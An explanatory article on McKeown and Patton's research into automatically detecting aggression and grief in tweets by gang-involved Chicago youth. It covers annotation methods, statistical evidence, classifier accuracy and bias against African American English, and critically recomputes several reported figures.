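# Kathleen McKeown and Desmond Patton's research on detecting grief and aggression in tweets by gang-involved youth

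## What were McKeown and Patton trying to do, and whose tweets did they study?

Between 2016 and 2020, Kathleen McKeown, a computer scientist, and Desmond Patton, a social work scholar, both then at Columbia University in New York, worked with colleagues on software that labels tweets by gang-involved young people in Chicago as "aggression", "loss" or "other". "Aggression" covers insults, threats, taunts, bragging about violence and challenges to authority. "Loss", which the team at first called grief, covers expressions of grief, sadness or trauma and mentions of a death or an imprisonment. "Other" covers everything else. The team wanted to alert outreach workers so they could step in before mourning turned into retaliation.

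McKeown works in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that analyses and produces human language, and she headed Columbia's Data Science Institute when the project began. Patton arrived at Columbia in 2015. For his dissertation he had followed 20 high-achieving young men at a Chicago charter school, and a few of them later told him about a Twitter war between two rappers that ended in a death. He calls this his "jumping off point" in Columbia News' *Faculty Q&A*. He founded the SAFE Lab, which studies how young people of colour deal with violence online and offline. The lab moved to the University of Pennsylvania in 2022.

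Social workers read and labelled the tweets, and computer scientists consulted them closely while building the programs, as Blevins, Kwiatkowski and colleagues describe in *Automatically Processing Tweets from Gang-Involved Youth* (2016). The young people wrote in African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary, which most language software of the period handled poorly. They mixed it with gang slang, abbreviations and emojis; in one tweet, "smoke" meant "kill". Both groups of researchers needed help understanding the tweets, so the team hired two 18-year-old Black men from a Chicago neighbourhood with high rates of violence to explain them. The computer scientists found that their own guesses were often wrong.

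### The problem the tool was meant to solve

Patton and two co-authors had named the problem "internet banging" in 2013. In *Gang violence on the digital street*, Patton, Lane and colleagues (2016) use the term for gang-involved young people bragging, posting videos of fights, and insulting and threatening others on social media. In the Columbia interview, Patton gives the example of someone who writes that he misses a dead friend. A member of an opposing group insults the dead man, and the replies keep coming.

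Some outreach workers already searched for such exchanges by hand, as Chang, Zhong and colleagues note in *Detecting Gang-Involved Escalation on Social Media Using Context* (2018), but they could not read everything. Patton argued in The Trace (2017), a news site about gun violence, that prevention programmes built around face-to-face mediation lacked the capacity to follow thousands of users trading insults. Researchers had the same difficulty. Patton, McKeown and colleagues observed in *Using Natural Language Processing and Qualitative Analysis to Intervene in Gang Violence* (2016) that hand-coding every post is too slow for large collections. Software could discard the irrelevant posts and leave people to judge the rest.

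McKeown told Martineau (2017), in *When Words on Twitter Trigger Real-World Violence*, that the team hoped to move from single tweets to the conversations behind them, so that those who intervene would "know why the teenagers are upset or angry and how to defuse the situation." Cure Violence, a Chicago-based nonprofit, was to interpret the flagged posts and decide how to respond.

In the Columbia interview, during his second year there, Patton wondered whether clusters of aggressive posts, cross-referenced with Chicago crime records, might predict violence. By 2019, in University of Chicago Magazine's *Social work meets social media*, he was firm that the software could not predict crime and was not meant to.

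### Gakirah Barnes and the growth of the data

The project started with the Twitter account of Gakirah Barnes, who grew up in Woodlawn, on Chicago's South Side. Her father died in a shooting before her first birthday, according to the case study by Patton and colleagues. She joined a gang at 13 or 14 (the team's papers differ). She opened her account in December 2011 and had posted over 27,000 tweets by 11 April 2014, when she was fatally shot at 17. She wrote about friends and relationships, threatened rivals and mourned the dead. Her handle, @TyquanAssassin, commemorated her friend Tyquan Tyler.

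Nobody has established how many people she shot, if any. Blevins and colleagues state as fact that she had nine killings "to her name". The case study, drawing on a newspaper article, reports a rumour that she had killed or shot up to 20 rivals, which is a much looser claim than nine killings. In his December 2018 talk, *Can AI Reduce Gang Violence or Cause More Harm?*, Patton (2018) gave nearly the same figure as the case study, called it an allegation, and noted that she never faced a murder charge. At the time of the talk, police had not charged anyone with killing her.

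Patton noticed that in Barnes's tweets, she mourned a friend at 10:53 one morning and vowed revenge less than ten minutes later. News reports suggested to him that the friend had died in a confrontation with police, but she threatened gang rivals. If grief regularly came before threats, a tool that recognised it could give people more time to intervene.

The first dataset, used by Blevins and colleagues, had only 820 tweets by Barnes and people she communicated with. Of these, 718 came from 34 days in March and April 2014, during which police shot her friend Raason "Lil B" Shaw and she herself died. The other 102 came from a week in January. Two years later Chang and colleagues had 4,936 labelled tweets, plus about one million unlabelled ones from 279 users, from which a program could learn the vocabulary. They found most of these users by snowball sampling, which starts from known people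 and moves outward through their contacts. Barnes's 14 most frequent correspondents led to 214 accounts. The other 65 came from her followers, ranked by a score for which the team cites a census of Islamic State supporters on Twitter.

Chang and colleagues call the result a representative sample of Twitter dialogue between youth in Chicago neighbourhoods with high levels of gang activity. That seems too strong, because every account entered the collection through its connection with one unusually prominent person. Such a connection doesn't prove gang membership, so "gang-involved" describes the network better than it describes each person in it.

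### The measures

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to label new texts. Suppose a test set contains 40 aggressive tweets, and the classifier flags 50 tweets as aggressive, of which 30 are. Its precision, the share of flagged tweets that are aggressive, is 30/50, or 60%. Its recall, the share of aggressive tweets that it flagged, is 30/40, or 75%. The F-score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P + R), here about 67%. It is closer to the lower of the two, so a program cannot get a high score just by flagging everything.

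The macro F-score averages the F-scores of all the labels and counts each label equally. This matters a lot here because Chang and colleagues had 329 aggression tweets, 734 loss tweets and 3,873 others, so a program that called every tweet "other" would be right 78% of the time but would never alert anyone to aggression or loss.

Because of the same imbalance, researchers report kappa rather than just how often two annotators (the people who assign labels) agree. Two annotators who assigned labels at random in the proportions just given would still agree on about 64% of tweets. Kappa corrects for this by taking the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, then dividing by one minus the chance agreement, so perfect agreement gives 1. If two annotators with those label proportions agreed on 82% of tweets, kappa would be (0.82 − 0.64)/(1 − 0.64), or 0.5.

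### Does grief come before aggression?

Patton, Rambow and colleagues ran the main statistical test of the premise in *Expressions of loss predict aggressive comments on Twitter among gang-involved youth* (2018), which McKeown did not co-author. They ran two analyses on 2,256 labelled tweets from 235 users in Barnes's network.

One was a regression that predicts how many aggressive tweets a user posts on a given day. In simplified form:

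log(expected aggressive tweets) = a + u + b₁L₁ + b₂L₂ + b₃L₃ + b₄L₄

Here L₁ is the number of loss tweets the user posted one day earlier, L₂ the number two days earlier, and so on. The term u gives each user a baseline, so that habitually aggressive users do not distort the comparison. Because the left side is a logarithm, each loss tweet multiplies the expected number of aggressive tweets instead of adding a fixed amount. Aggressive tweets rose 13% one day after a loss tweet (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 23%) and 21% after two days (12 to 30%). The researchers found no effect at three and four days. They proposed using the two days after a loss tweet to offer grief counselling and other support.

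These are relative increases from a low baseline. For a user who posts one aggressive tweet every ten days, a 13% rise increases the expected number per day from 0.1 to 0.113. The listed predictors also don't include how much a user was tweeting overall. A shooting that gets a whole network talking could increase both kinds of tweet for several days without one leading to the other.

Before the regression, the researchers ran a permutation test, which checks whether a pattern would appear if order did not matter. For each user, they counted how often one label followed another in consecutive tweets within 24 hours, then averaged these frequencies across users. They shuffled the order of the tweets 1,000 times and recorded the share of shuffles that gave a higher average than the real order. A small share, or p-value, means that chance rarely produces an average that high.

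The results support the claim that each label tends to follow itself, which is narrower than the claim in the paper's title. The p-values are 0 for aggression after aggression, 0 for loss after loss, and 0.03 for other after other. For aggression directly after loss, the p-value is 0.217, well above the usual threshold of 0.05, or 0.995 if one reads the table's rows and columns the other way round. Patton and colleagues nonetheless present the test as evidence of a sequential relationship between the labels.

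The two analyses do not strictly contradict each other, since aggression could rise over two days without appearing in the very next tweet. But only 25 of the 235 users ever went from a loss tweet to an aggressive one, and a handful of accounts may be responsible for much of the effect. The premise is plausible for this network, but the evidence is rather thin, and nothing here supports it as a rule about grieving teenagers in general.

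### Do the posts match events offline?

Forrest Stuart, a Stanford sociologist who spent years doing fieldwork on Chicago's South Side, objected to the way such studies read tweets. In *A human-machine partnered approach for identifying social media signals*, Stuart, Riley and Pourreza (2020) argue that earlier researchers relied on "decontextualized and disembodied tweets" without spending time with the people who wrote them. This made it hard to know what a post meant or whether something offline had prompted it. Patton's team did have local interpreters, which answers part of the objection. But interpreters can only say how a tweet looks to someone from the area, and the team could not ask Barnes what she meant because she had died.

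Stuart and his co-authors first learned from interviews and observation that residents mourned with three phrases in particular, "RIP", "Rest Up" and "Long Live". They searched tweets from 2012 to 2016 for these phrases combined with the names of gangs and their territories. Filtering left 12,486 tweets tied to 18 territories. They then picked out the 114 days with the sharpest surges of grief and looked for a death that could explain each. They found one for 91 of the days, about 80%. They report 83.4%, which is the average of the territories' separate rates, and those ranged from 25% to 100%.

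Online grief in these neighbourhoods usually refers to a real death, though often not a recent one. Only 30 of the 91 matched surges came right after somebody died. Another 35 fell on anniversaries such as birthdays and dates of death, and 26 fitted neither pattern. But Stuart and colleagues acknowledge that the surges cover a minority of the period's homicides, so an outreach worker who relied on them would miss many bereavements.

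The fieldwork also showed that residents with no gang affiliation included the local gang's name in their mourning tweets, sometimes to show they weren't hostile to the gang and sometimes because its name had become the usual name for the neighbourhood.

### From threats to shootings

The 2018 study measured only tweets, not acts of violence. Blevins and colleagues left the relation between aggressive tweets and violence for future work. Chang and colleagues cite earlier research for that relation but do not test it.

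Stuart's ethnography suggests that the link is weak. He spent 20 to 50 hours a week for two years observing 60 young men from five gang factions, and went through their posts with them. He told Stanford News that most online challenges never led to offline violence and that some were attempts to avoid it (*Gang-associated youth avoid violence by acting tough online, Stanford sociologist finds*, 2019). One young man, "Tevin", posed for photographs with a borrowed pistol and posted them over a week so that rivals would think he was armed.

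Stuart separates three kinds of challenge. The most common is "cross-referencing", in which someone digs up an old, embarrassing picture to show that a rival's tough image is false. In "calling bluffs", someone dares a rival to act on a boast. The dangerous kind is "catching lacking", in which someone confronts a rival on camera while he is at school, at work or out with his family. Chicago's police department disputed Stuart's general picture. Its spokesman told WBEZ, in *Study: Cops Overstate Effects Of Social Media On Chicago Gang Violence*, about several incidents in which people had been shot for taunting rivals on live streams. Stuart and the police can both be right. If gang-affiliated Chicagoans post hundreds of insults and threats a day, as Stuart says, a few can end in shootings while nearly all lead to no violence. Even an accurate detector of aggression would then mostly flag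 posts that no violence follows.

Stuart suggests in later slides, *Social Media and Violence* (2024), that the posts most directly linked to violence are mundane ones that reveal where somebody is. Barnes's death may be an example. Her last original tweet included her address, and Patton thought it likely that a tweet had shown her killer where to find her. A post that only gives a location would fall under "other". This is less of a problem for detecting loss, because a bereaved teenager may need help whether or not a shooting would have followed.

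More recently, Leverso, Diouane and Mohler (2025) tried to estimate how often gang shootings set off hostile comments online and how often those comments set off shootings. *Measuring Online–Offline Spillover of Gang Violence Using Bivariate Hawkes Processes* combined police records of 566 gang shootings with 9,873 confrontations on a Facebook page about Chicago's Latino gangs. It used a model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of further events. Each shooting produced an estimated 0.068 negative comments about the victim's gang, or about one comment for every 15 shootings. Each negative comment produced an estimated 0.002 extra shootings, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The platform and the gangs differ from those in Barnes's network, and failing to detect a rare effect does not rule it out. But if the finding also holds for that network, many alerts would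 reach outreach workers after a shooting, perhaps still in time to prevent a reprisal.

*Words matter when gangs cyberbang* (2026) is more optimistic about prediction. It describes a model trained on 143,700 gang-affiliated tweets to predict counts of violent crime, and it treats follower counts, retweets and particular hashtags as signs that a threat is credible. Such a forecast could succeed even if posts caused no violence, because a shooting may set off both a burst of hostile tweets and the next shooting.

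## Who decides what a tweet means?

People had to label thousands of these tweets by hand before a program could learn to sort them, and the program would learn their mistakes too. Outsiders often misread the tweets, and Frey, Patton and colleagues (2018) give several examples in *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion*. The clapping-hands emoji can refer to a shooting, because "clap" is slang for shooting someone. "Smoke" can mean kill, but it also turns up in ordinary posts about marijuana. When one user denied having killed somebody's friend, the project's domain experts, who knew the community first-hand, recognised a lyric by the Chicago rapper Lil Durk, but an outsider could take the tweet as a reference to a real death.

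A post that quotes a lyric may still be aggressive, since someone can quote a song to taunt a rival. Frey and colleagues rule out aggression only if nothing else about the post suggests a conflict.

The words that signal grief are just as hard to guess. When Chang and colleagues asked their annotators which words they most associated with loss, the 40 answers included "free", "fly", "up" and "king". "Free" can come before the name of a friend in jail, and "up" is part of the mourning phrase "Rest Up".

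### The same name in two posts

In one tweet from the dataset of Chang and colleagues, the writer is high from smoking "DMoney". DMoney was a dead member of a rival gang, and the annotators labelled the tweet as aggression. Domain experts explained to Frey and colleagues that naming your marijuana after a dead rival is a way to insult his gang and look tough. An outsider might take DMoney for a kind of marijuana.

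Frey and colleagues discuss a different post that also mentions smoking and DMoney. Its writer is smoking "Jay", a rival whom the writer has allegedly killed, and is sad about DMoney, a friend whom Chicago police shot dead. DMoney's name is an insult in one post and an expression of grief in the other.

Both posts may be about the same man, seen from opposite sides. But both research teams altered the tweets so that nobody could search for them, and "DMoney" may stand in for two different names. In their error analysis, Chang and colleagues also attach the explanation about DMoney to the wrong tweet, in which somebody mourns a friend called Ty.

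To tell these posts apart, a reader has to know who has died and which side the writer is on, and neither fact is in the text. The post about Jay and DMoney taunts one dead man and mourns another, but the project's scheme allows only one label per tweet.

### From 26 codes to three labels

The team called its first coding method the Digital Urban Violence Analysis Approach. In 2016, Patton and colleagues gave about 800 tweets to the two young men they had hired in Chicago. For each tweet, the men wrote down their first reaction, described the tone and emotion, and explained the language. A social work professor and two master's students used these notes and a random sample of 50 posts to draw up 26 codes, including aggression, grief, threats, and talk about money and relationships.

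The social workers then went back to the posts they had coded as aggression or threat and asked why someone had written them. They did this in six steps:

1. Look for an event that could have set off the exchange, such as a killing or a dispute over territory.
2. Read the author's profile.
3. Note any people, gangs or places in the tweet.
4. Look for further clues in the replies, the punctuation and the capital letters.
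5. Judge the tone, since the tweet might be a joke or a rap lyric.
6. Find the point at which the conversation turned hostile.

They recoded the tweets using what they had learned and discussed the results with the data scientists and the Chicago assistants. Finally, they merged the 26 codes into aggression, loss and other.

The team gave two different reasons for the merger. Patton and colleagues wrote that the three groups followed from a pattern in the data and how often the codes occurred. Frey and colleagues wrote that the groups reflected how the themes might contribute to offline violence. The second explanation fits the result better, because "Other" includes health, happiness, status-seeking and conversations about women, which have little in common except that they had no obvious connection to violence.

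The merger also made "aggression" very broad. It includes hypervigilance, or being constantly on guard against danger. In one post that Frey and colleagues analyse, the writer warns that anyone could get shot and that nobody should be caught without a gun. This sounds more like fear than a threat, but it could count as aggression under the scheme. *Detecting and Reducing Bias in a High Stakes Domain* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes another aggression post, whose writer criticises people for demanding the release of jailed friends while sending them no money. The post is insulting, but it's hard to see why an outreach worker would need an alert about it.

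### Reading a tweet in context

By 2018 the team had two domain experts who had left gangs, one Black and one Latino. They were probably not the same pair as in 2016, since both of those men were Black. The head of a violence-prevention organisation in Chicago chose them, and Columbia's School of Social Work hired them. They began by interpreting 185 tweets. At first they didn't think of their knowledge as expertise, so they left out things they assumed everyone knew. The researchers addressed this by having them annotate tweets together with people unfamiliar with gang life.

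Master's students in social work did most of the labelling. They studied the experts' interpretations, maps of gang territory, local news and YouTube videos, then practised on 100 posts and immersed themselves in 20 accounts. A supervisor corrected their practice work using the experts' readings. After that, each student labelled 100 tweets a week with a procedure called Contextual Analysis of Social Media (CASM):

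1. Write down a first impression of the post without looking at its context, in order to expose any assumptions.
2. Study the words, emojis and hashtags, and look up anything unfamiliar.
3. Examine the author, the author's network, any offline event behind the post, how far the post has spread and how people have responded.
4. Compare the new interpretation with the first impression, and give the evidence for any change.
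5. Check the interpretation against the community's knowledge. Two students read each tweet, and a domain expert or a SAFE Lab specialist settles their disagreements.

The last step settles only disagreements, so if both students misread a tweet in the same way, the error may go unnoticed. The domain experts kept coding a random sample of posts throughout, which would have caught some of these errors.

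### What agreement between annotators can prove

On the 2016 test set, the two students reached a kappa of 0.62, which Patton and colleagues call moderate agreement. In 2018, Chang and colleagues had two annotators review each of 3,000 tweets. Before anyone resolved the disagreements, kappa was 0.94 for aggression and 0.83 for loss, so the annotators were very consistent, especially about aggression. These figures aren't strictly comparable with the 2016 one, which covers the whole scheme rather than a single label.

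But two annotators who misread every tweet in the same way would still have a kappa of 1. The students had learned from the same experts and practice material, so they were likely to make the same mistakes. If nobody had told them about the Lil Durk song, both could have labelled the lyric as aggression, and their agreement would have raised kappa. To find out whether a label captures the author's meaning, researchers would have to compare it with the author's own explanation, and none of these agreement figures involves that comparison.

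The domain experts had to guess too. One read a tweet as advice not to inform on an accomplice, because someone who informs will eventually leave jail and face the consequences. He concluded from an emoji that the writer had learned this from experience. Frey and colleagues note that the tweet never mentions getting caught committing a crime.

In 2019, Zhong and colleagues asked domain experts to re-examine the 329 tweets labelled as aggression. Although agreement on the original labels had been high, the experts marked 39 of the tweets (12%) as controversial because they now read them as non-aggressive. The experts could consult online dictionaries and Reddit threads, which suggests that at least some were trained researchers rather than young people from the neighbourhoods.

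Zhong and colleagues describe a hard-to-label post that curses the system, the state and the drug police, and contains both a middle finger and a sad face. Its insults and challenge to authority fit the aggression label, but the experts thought loss was the better one. Police had recently arrested someone close to the writer on a drug charge, and the experts read the post as grief over what institutions had done. The choice matters because an outreach worker would approach a grieving person differently from someone making threats.

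The 12% may understate the problem, because Zhong and colleagues report no similar review of the 4,607 tweets labelled as loss or other, where any overlooked aggression would be. They also kept the old labels in their experiments to compare their results with those of Chang and colleagues, so the programs still learned from labels that the experts doubted.

### Does context improve the labels?

Zhong and colleagues also recorded how often the experts needed information from outside the tweet. The experts could answer this question for 181 of the 329 aggression tweets, and they had relied on an outside source for 107 of those, or 59%. They couldn't answer it for the other 148, often because of Twitter's access rules. In 55 of the 329 tweets, they found no words that justified the label, so the aggression came entirely from the context. This is good evidence that context often determines the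 label, though it doesn't show that the label is correct.

In a 2020 paper on CASM, Patton, McKeown and four colleagues tested whether labeling tweets with the procedure helps a program classify them. They trained the same classifier once on hand labels made with CASM and once on labels based on whether a tweet contained words associated with aggression or loss. The macro F-score was 64.26 with the hand labels and 52.00 with the word-based labels.

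This shows that careful human labelling beats word-matching, which is useful to know because word-matching takes much less work. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of context. People who read only the text of a tweet can still spot sarcasm, follow grammar and notice that "smoke" refers to marijuana, none of which is possible with a word list. Those abilities could account for most of the 12-point gap. A better test would have compared hand labels made with and without context. In CASM, students already give a first impression before they look at the context, so the team could have collected a label at that stage too.

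### How much power did the experts have?

Frey and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their approach. The two experts cannot represent everyone in these neighbourhoods, and they sometimes interpreted the same post differently. The researchers suggest that upbringing, bias and past trauma can affect how someone interprets a post. Gang conflicts change constantly, and the meaning of posts changes with them, so the students needed regular help from the experts. The research methods also kept changing, which made it difficult to retrain the experts for new tasks.

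Frey and colleagues conclude that a post may have no single right meaning, and they welcome conflicting interpretations as a way to understand it. That view is hard to reconcile with the rest of the project, because the classifier needed one label per tweet. When two students disagreed, an expert had to choose the more accurate reading, and the data kept no record of the uncertainty. The team could have kept several labels for a disputed post, or recorded how confident the annotators were.

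The experts had considerable influence over how individual tweets were interpreted, but apparently little over the project's purpose. They joined a study that already aimed to detect aggression and loss. Social workers wrote the codebook, and the researchers decided which organisations should receive the data. Frey and colleagues thank the young men in a note but do not include them as authors. They argue that domain experts should help design solutions and hold researchers accountable, and acknowledge that the project still needed ways to involve them in all parts of the work. With more power, the experts might have objected to classifying fear as aggression, or asked for a different tool.

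### Do newer language models still need speakers' judgement?

McKeown and Patton later worked with Nicholas Deas, a computer scientist at Columbia, to study how software handles African American English in general. Their *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023) tested large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, by having them rewrite African American English texts in mainstream English and vice versa. The models routinely failed to preserve the meaning and tone of the African American English texts, according to a summary in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026).

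The group then studied the text that such models learn from. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used an automatic classifier from 2016 to search 12 large text collections for African American English. Three native speakers with a background in linguistics checked 1,054 texts that the classifier had picked out from one of the collections. They found features of African American English in 44.7% of the texts to which the classifier gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those to which it gave at least 0.9. The classifier was therefore wrong most often when it gave the highest probabilities, although only 120 documents in the collection scored that high. Many of the texts without such features were lists of search terms and rappers' names.

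The researchers could not have noticed this without the speakers. But the speakers did not always agree. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.75 on whether a text contained features of African American English, but only 0.19 on whether a language model should produce such a text. On whether the text reinforced stereotypes, it was −0.02, no better than chance. Asking three speakers instead of two Chicago experts evidently doesn't produce a single community view.

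The classifier in that study was nine years old, so the result is weak evidence about newer models. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025), a study by other researchers, is closer to the Chicago problem. It tested emotion detection on 875 tweets from Los Angeles with varying amounts of African American English. Only African Americans who speak the variety judged the tweets with many of its features. The popular program SpanEmo wrongly detected anger in 25% of the non-angry tweets with few or none of these features, but in 60% of those with many. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini made far fewer such mistakes overall, but its rate was still 2.8 times as high for the tweets with many features. On anger, the models agreed more with annotators from outside the community than with those inside it.

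Dorn and colleagues had only three annotators from the community, and a single person labelled about a quarter of the tweets with many features of the variety. Still, their study is the best evidence here that newer models need speakers' judgement. The models would have looked more accurate on anger if the researchers had used outsiders' labels instead of speakers' labels.

Models have made more progress with grammar. De Timmerman and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, to find five grammatical features of African American English in 100 interview excerpts, such as the missing verb in "she fun". With its reasoning mode on, the model reached a macro F-score of 91%, compared with 73% for an older specialised program. The researchers scored it against one trained linguist's judgements. Recognising a grammatical feature is also much easier than interpreting a post about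 DMoney, which requires knowing who he was and how he died.

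## How well did the programs detect aggression and loss, and for what reasons?

The team trained three main classifiers on these labels. By 2018 the best one was fairly good at detecting loss but still poor at detecting aggression. In 2019 the researchers found that some of its aggression flags depended on words such as "a" and "on", which have nothing to do with violence.

### 2016: a glossary, an emotion dictionary and two stages

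Many language programs start by tagging each word as a noun, a verb and so on. A Stanford tagger trained on news articles correctly tagged only 34.8% of the words in the tweets the researchers used for tuning (the development set). A tagger designed for Twitter got 81.5% right. Blevins and colleagues trained their own tagger on about 1,800 ordinary tweets and 616 from Barnes's network, and it got 89.8% right. On the test set, which came from a different month, it beat the Twitter tagger by under four percentage points, compared with about eight on the development set.

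They also wanted to measure the emotion in each tweet. The Dictionary of Affect in Language scores more than 8,000 English words for how pleasant, intense and easy to picture they are, but it covers only standard English. The team therefore rewrote about 400 tweets in standard English and used machine translation software to match the original words with their counterparts. The resulting glossary covered 43.6% of the nonstandard words, and 83.2% of its translations were correct. Wiktionary covered 47.7%, but only 45.1% of its definitions fitted these tweets.

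For emojis, the program used the official Unicode descriptions. Presumably the clapping hands then counted as applause even when the writer meant gunfire.

The classifier was a support vector machine, which gives each feature of a tweet (a word, a pair of words, a tag or an emotion score) a positive or negative weight. It adds up the weights and labels the tweet according to whether the total is above or below a cut-off. Training sets the weights so that the cut-off separates the labelled examples by as wide a margin as possible.

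The team found that a program could tell aggression from loss quite easily once all the other tweets were removed. So they built one with two stages. The first filtered out the "other" tweets, and the second sorted the remaining tweets into aggression or loss.

On the 102 test tweets, the F-score was 62.3% for aggression and 63.6% for loss. (The paper's introduction swaps these two figures.) A simpler program that used only single words scored 48.6% and 57.8%. Precision was below 50% for both labels, but Blevins and colleagues stressed recall, which they reported as 92.3% for aggression and 93.3% for loss, because outreach workers could ignore a false alarm but could not respond to a tweet they never saw. Patton, MacBeth and colleagues (2018) repeated the recall figure for loss and made the same argument in *Accommodating Grief on Twitter*.

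### Did the 2016 program really find over 92% of the relevant tweets?

The two-stage program probably did not achieve the reported recall. Its first stage found only 80% of the aggression and loss tweets in the test set, and the second stage could not recover tweets that the first had discarded. The published percentages imply that the test set contained 35 aggression tweets and 16 loss tweets, so the first stage must have discarded about ten. A program with the reported recall would have missed fewer than four.

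The reported percentages make sense if Blevins and colleagues counted only the tweets that reached the second stage. The program would then have found 24 of 26 aggression tweets and 14 of 15 loss tweets, which matches those percentages exactly. Over the whole test set, its recall would be 69% (24 of 35) for aggression and 88% (14 of 16) for loss.

The F-scores would fall too, to about 56% for aggression and 62% for loss. A one-stage version of the program also scored 56% on aggression, so the second stage may not have improved detection of aggression. The lower scores are inferred from rounded numbers, because Blevins and colleagues don't explain how they counted. An outreach worker who trusted the published figure would expect the program to miss one aggressive tweet in 13, but it may have missed nearly one in three.

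The test set was also very small, with only 16 loss tweets, so a single tweet changes the recall for loss by six points. Performance seems to have depended on when the tweets were posted. The one-stage version scored 74.1% for aggression on the development set, which came from the same weeks as the training data, and 56.0% on the test set, which came from another month. Some of that drop is normal, because the researchers had chosen the program's features using the development set.

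### Early signs of bad reasons

One advantage of a support vector machine is that researchers can read its weights. For loss, Patton, MacBeth and colleagues found the highest weights on "RIP", "free", "damn" and the praying-hands emoji, which are all sensible. But they also report that the program wrongly labelled a tweet as loss because of the gang abbreviation "STL", an emoji and the word "a". The team had kept words like "a" because they helped the program recognise nouns in nonstandard text.

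Terra Blevins, the first author of the 2016 paper, found a similar problem as an undergraduate. In *Natural Language Processing Applications for Prediction of Violence in Gang-Related Social Media* (2017), she describes a tool that explained each decision in plain English by listing the three features that counted most towards the label and the one that counted most against it. When the program labelled one harmless tweet as aggression, the strongest evidence was the word "gang". These users often mentioned their gangs in posts that had nothing to do with violence.

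The social workers thought the explanations would confuse their intended users. The annotators had considered the whole situation behind a tweet, while the program relied on single words and a few scores. Blevins concluded that the tool might be more useful for finding bias in the classifier than for persuading people to trust it.

### 2018: learning from a million unlabelled tweets

The 2016 program needed a glossary that people had to keep updating because slang changes quickly. Chang and colleagues replaced the glossary with resources that software could build from the team's million unlabelled tweets.

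The most important of these were word embeddings, which here represent each word as a list of 300 numbers. Training adjusts the numbers so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. If two slang terms for a gun appear in similar sentences, a classifier can treat them alike even if only one of them occurs in the labelled tweets.

The classifier did best with embeddings from the community's own tweets, reaching a macro F-score of 67.2%. Embeddings from general Twitter data gave 63.0%. Embeddings from a separate collection of 1.1 million tweets in African American English gave 61.2%, which was no better than starting from random numbers (62.9%). One post describes a friend as "thirsty", meaning ready to kill someone. The classifier labelled it as aggression with the community's embeddings but not with the general Twitter ones.

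This is good evidence that the language was specific to these users, but it also raises doubt about how well the program would work for anyone else. Chang and colleagues shuffled the labelled tweets before dividing them into training and test sets, so tweets by the same person, or even from the same conversation, could end up in both. The program might do worse on tweets by new users or from a different year.

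The second resource was a lexicon that scored words for aggression and loss. The annotators supplied 29 words for aggression and 40 for loss. Software linked words used in similar ways into a network and simulated random walks through it, starting from the annotators' words. The more likely a walk was to reach a word, the higher that word's score. A new slang term could therefore get a score without anybody translating it.

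### Adding the user's history

Chang and colleagues fed the embeddings into two convolutional neural networks, one to estimate the probability of aggression and the other the probability of loss. Each network slides small filters along the tweet, each covering one or two words at a time. A filter produces a high value when the words match a pattern that training has linked to the network's label. The network keeps each filter's highest value and combines these values into a probability.

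They then added three kinds of context:

- **Recent emotion.** The program added up the lexicon scores of the user's tweets over the previous two days.
- **Recent subjects.** It averaged the embeddings of the user's tweets over the previous 90 days, giving each tweet a weight of 2^(−t/22.5), where t is its age in days. A tweet from 45 days ago counted a quarter as much as one from today.
- **Interactions.** If the tweet mentioned or retweeted another user, the program averaged the embeddings of all the tweets that involved both people.

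Chang and colleagues point out that the two-day window matches the period in which Patton and colleagues found more aggression after expressions of loss. But two days was the shortest window Chang's team tried, so a single day might have worked even better. Both studies also used tweets from Barnes's network, so they aren't independent.

The table compares the new program with the 2016 program, which Chang and colleagues retrained on the larger dataset. All figures are percentages.

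| Program | Aggression precision | Aggression recall | Aggression F-score | Loss F-score | Macro F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 program, retrained | 36.4 | 31.3 | 33.7 | 71.2 | 65.3 |
| Neural network without context | 35.7 | 41.1 | 38.2 | 74.3 | 67.9 |
| Neural network with context | 38.3 | 46.4 | 42.0 | 75.9 | 69.8 |

Adding context raised the macro F-score by 1.9 points, and the improvement was statistically significant for every label. It is less clear that information about recent events in a user's life helped. Chang and colleagues also tried a fixed profile that averaged all of a user's tweets, and their context features beat it by only 0.7 points. If that comparison used the same network, more than half of the 1.9-point gain could have come from information about who was writing.

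### What an F-score of 42% means in practice

With a recall of 46.4%, the program would find about 153 of the 329 aggression tweets and miss 176. Its precision, the share of flagged tweets that are correct, was 38.3%, so it would flag about 399 tweets as aggression, 246 of them wrongly.

Loss was much easier to detect. By the same calculation, the program found about 537 of the 734 loss tweets, missed 197 and wrongly flagged 145 others. An outreach worker who read only the tweets flagged as aggression or loss would read about 1,080 instead of 4,936. That would save a lot of time, but the worker couldn't assume that an aggression flag was probably right, or that a user without one had posted nothing aggressive.

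The F-scores for aggression in 2016 (62.3%) and 2018 (42.0%) are hard to compare because they come from very different test sets. About a third of the 2016 test tweets were aggressive, compared with under 7% of the 2018 dataset. When aggression is rare, even a low rate of false flags can produce more false flags than correct ones.

The 2018 program wrongly flagged about 5% of the tweets that weren't aggressive. If it made errors at the same rates on the 2016 test set, it would correctly flag about 16 of the 35 aggressive tweets and wrongly flag about four of the other 67. Its precision would be about 82% and its F-score about 59%, without any change to the program. The retrained 2016 program is a fairer comparison, and the 2018 program beat it by more than eight points on aggression.

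### Would pictures have helped?

All three classifiers used only text and emojis. In *Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention* (2018), Blandfort, Patton, McKeown and colleagues tested a related system on 1,851 tweets that contained images. They measured average precision, which is high when a program ranks the tweets that deserve a label above those that don't.

For loss, text alone scored 0.81 and images alone 0.44. Images did better for aggression, scoring 0.55 compared with 0.42 for text, and adding the text to the images did not improve detection. Handguns and hand gestures were especially informative, although the software was bad at spotting handguns in these users' photographs, where they were rarely the main subject.

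These scores aren't comparable with the F-scores above, and Blandfort and colleagues counted a tweet as aggressive if even one annotator thought so. Still, the results suggest that the text classifiers detected aggression poorly partly because, in tweets with pictures, much of the evidence was in the pictures, which the classifiers didn't analyze.

### 2019: hiding one word at a time

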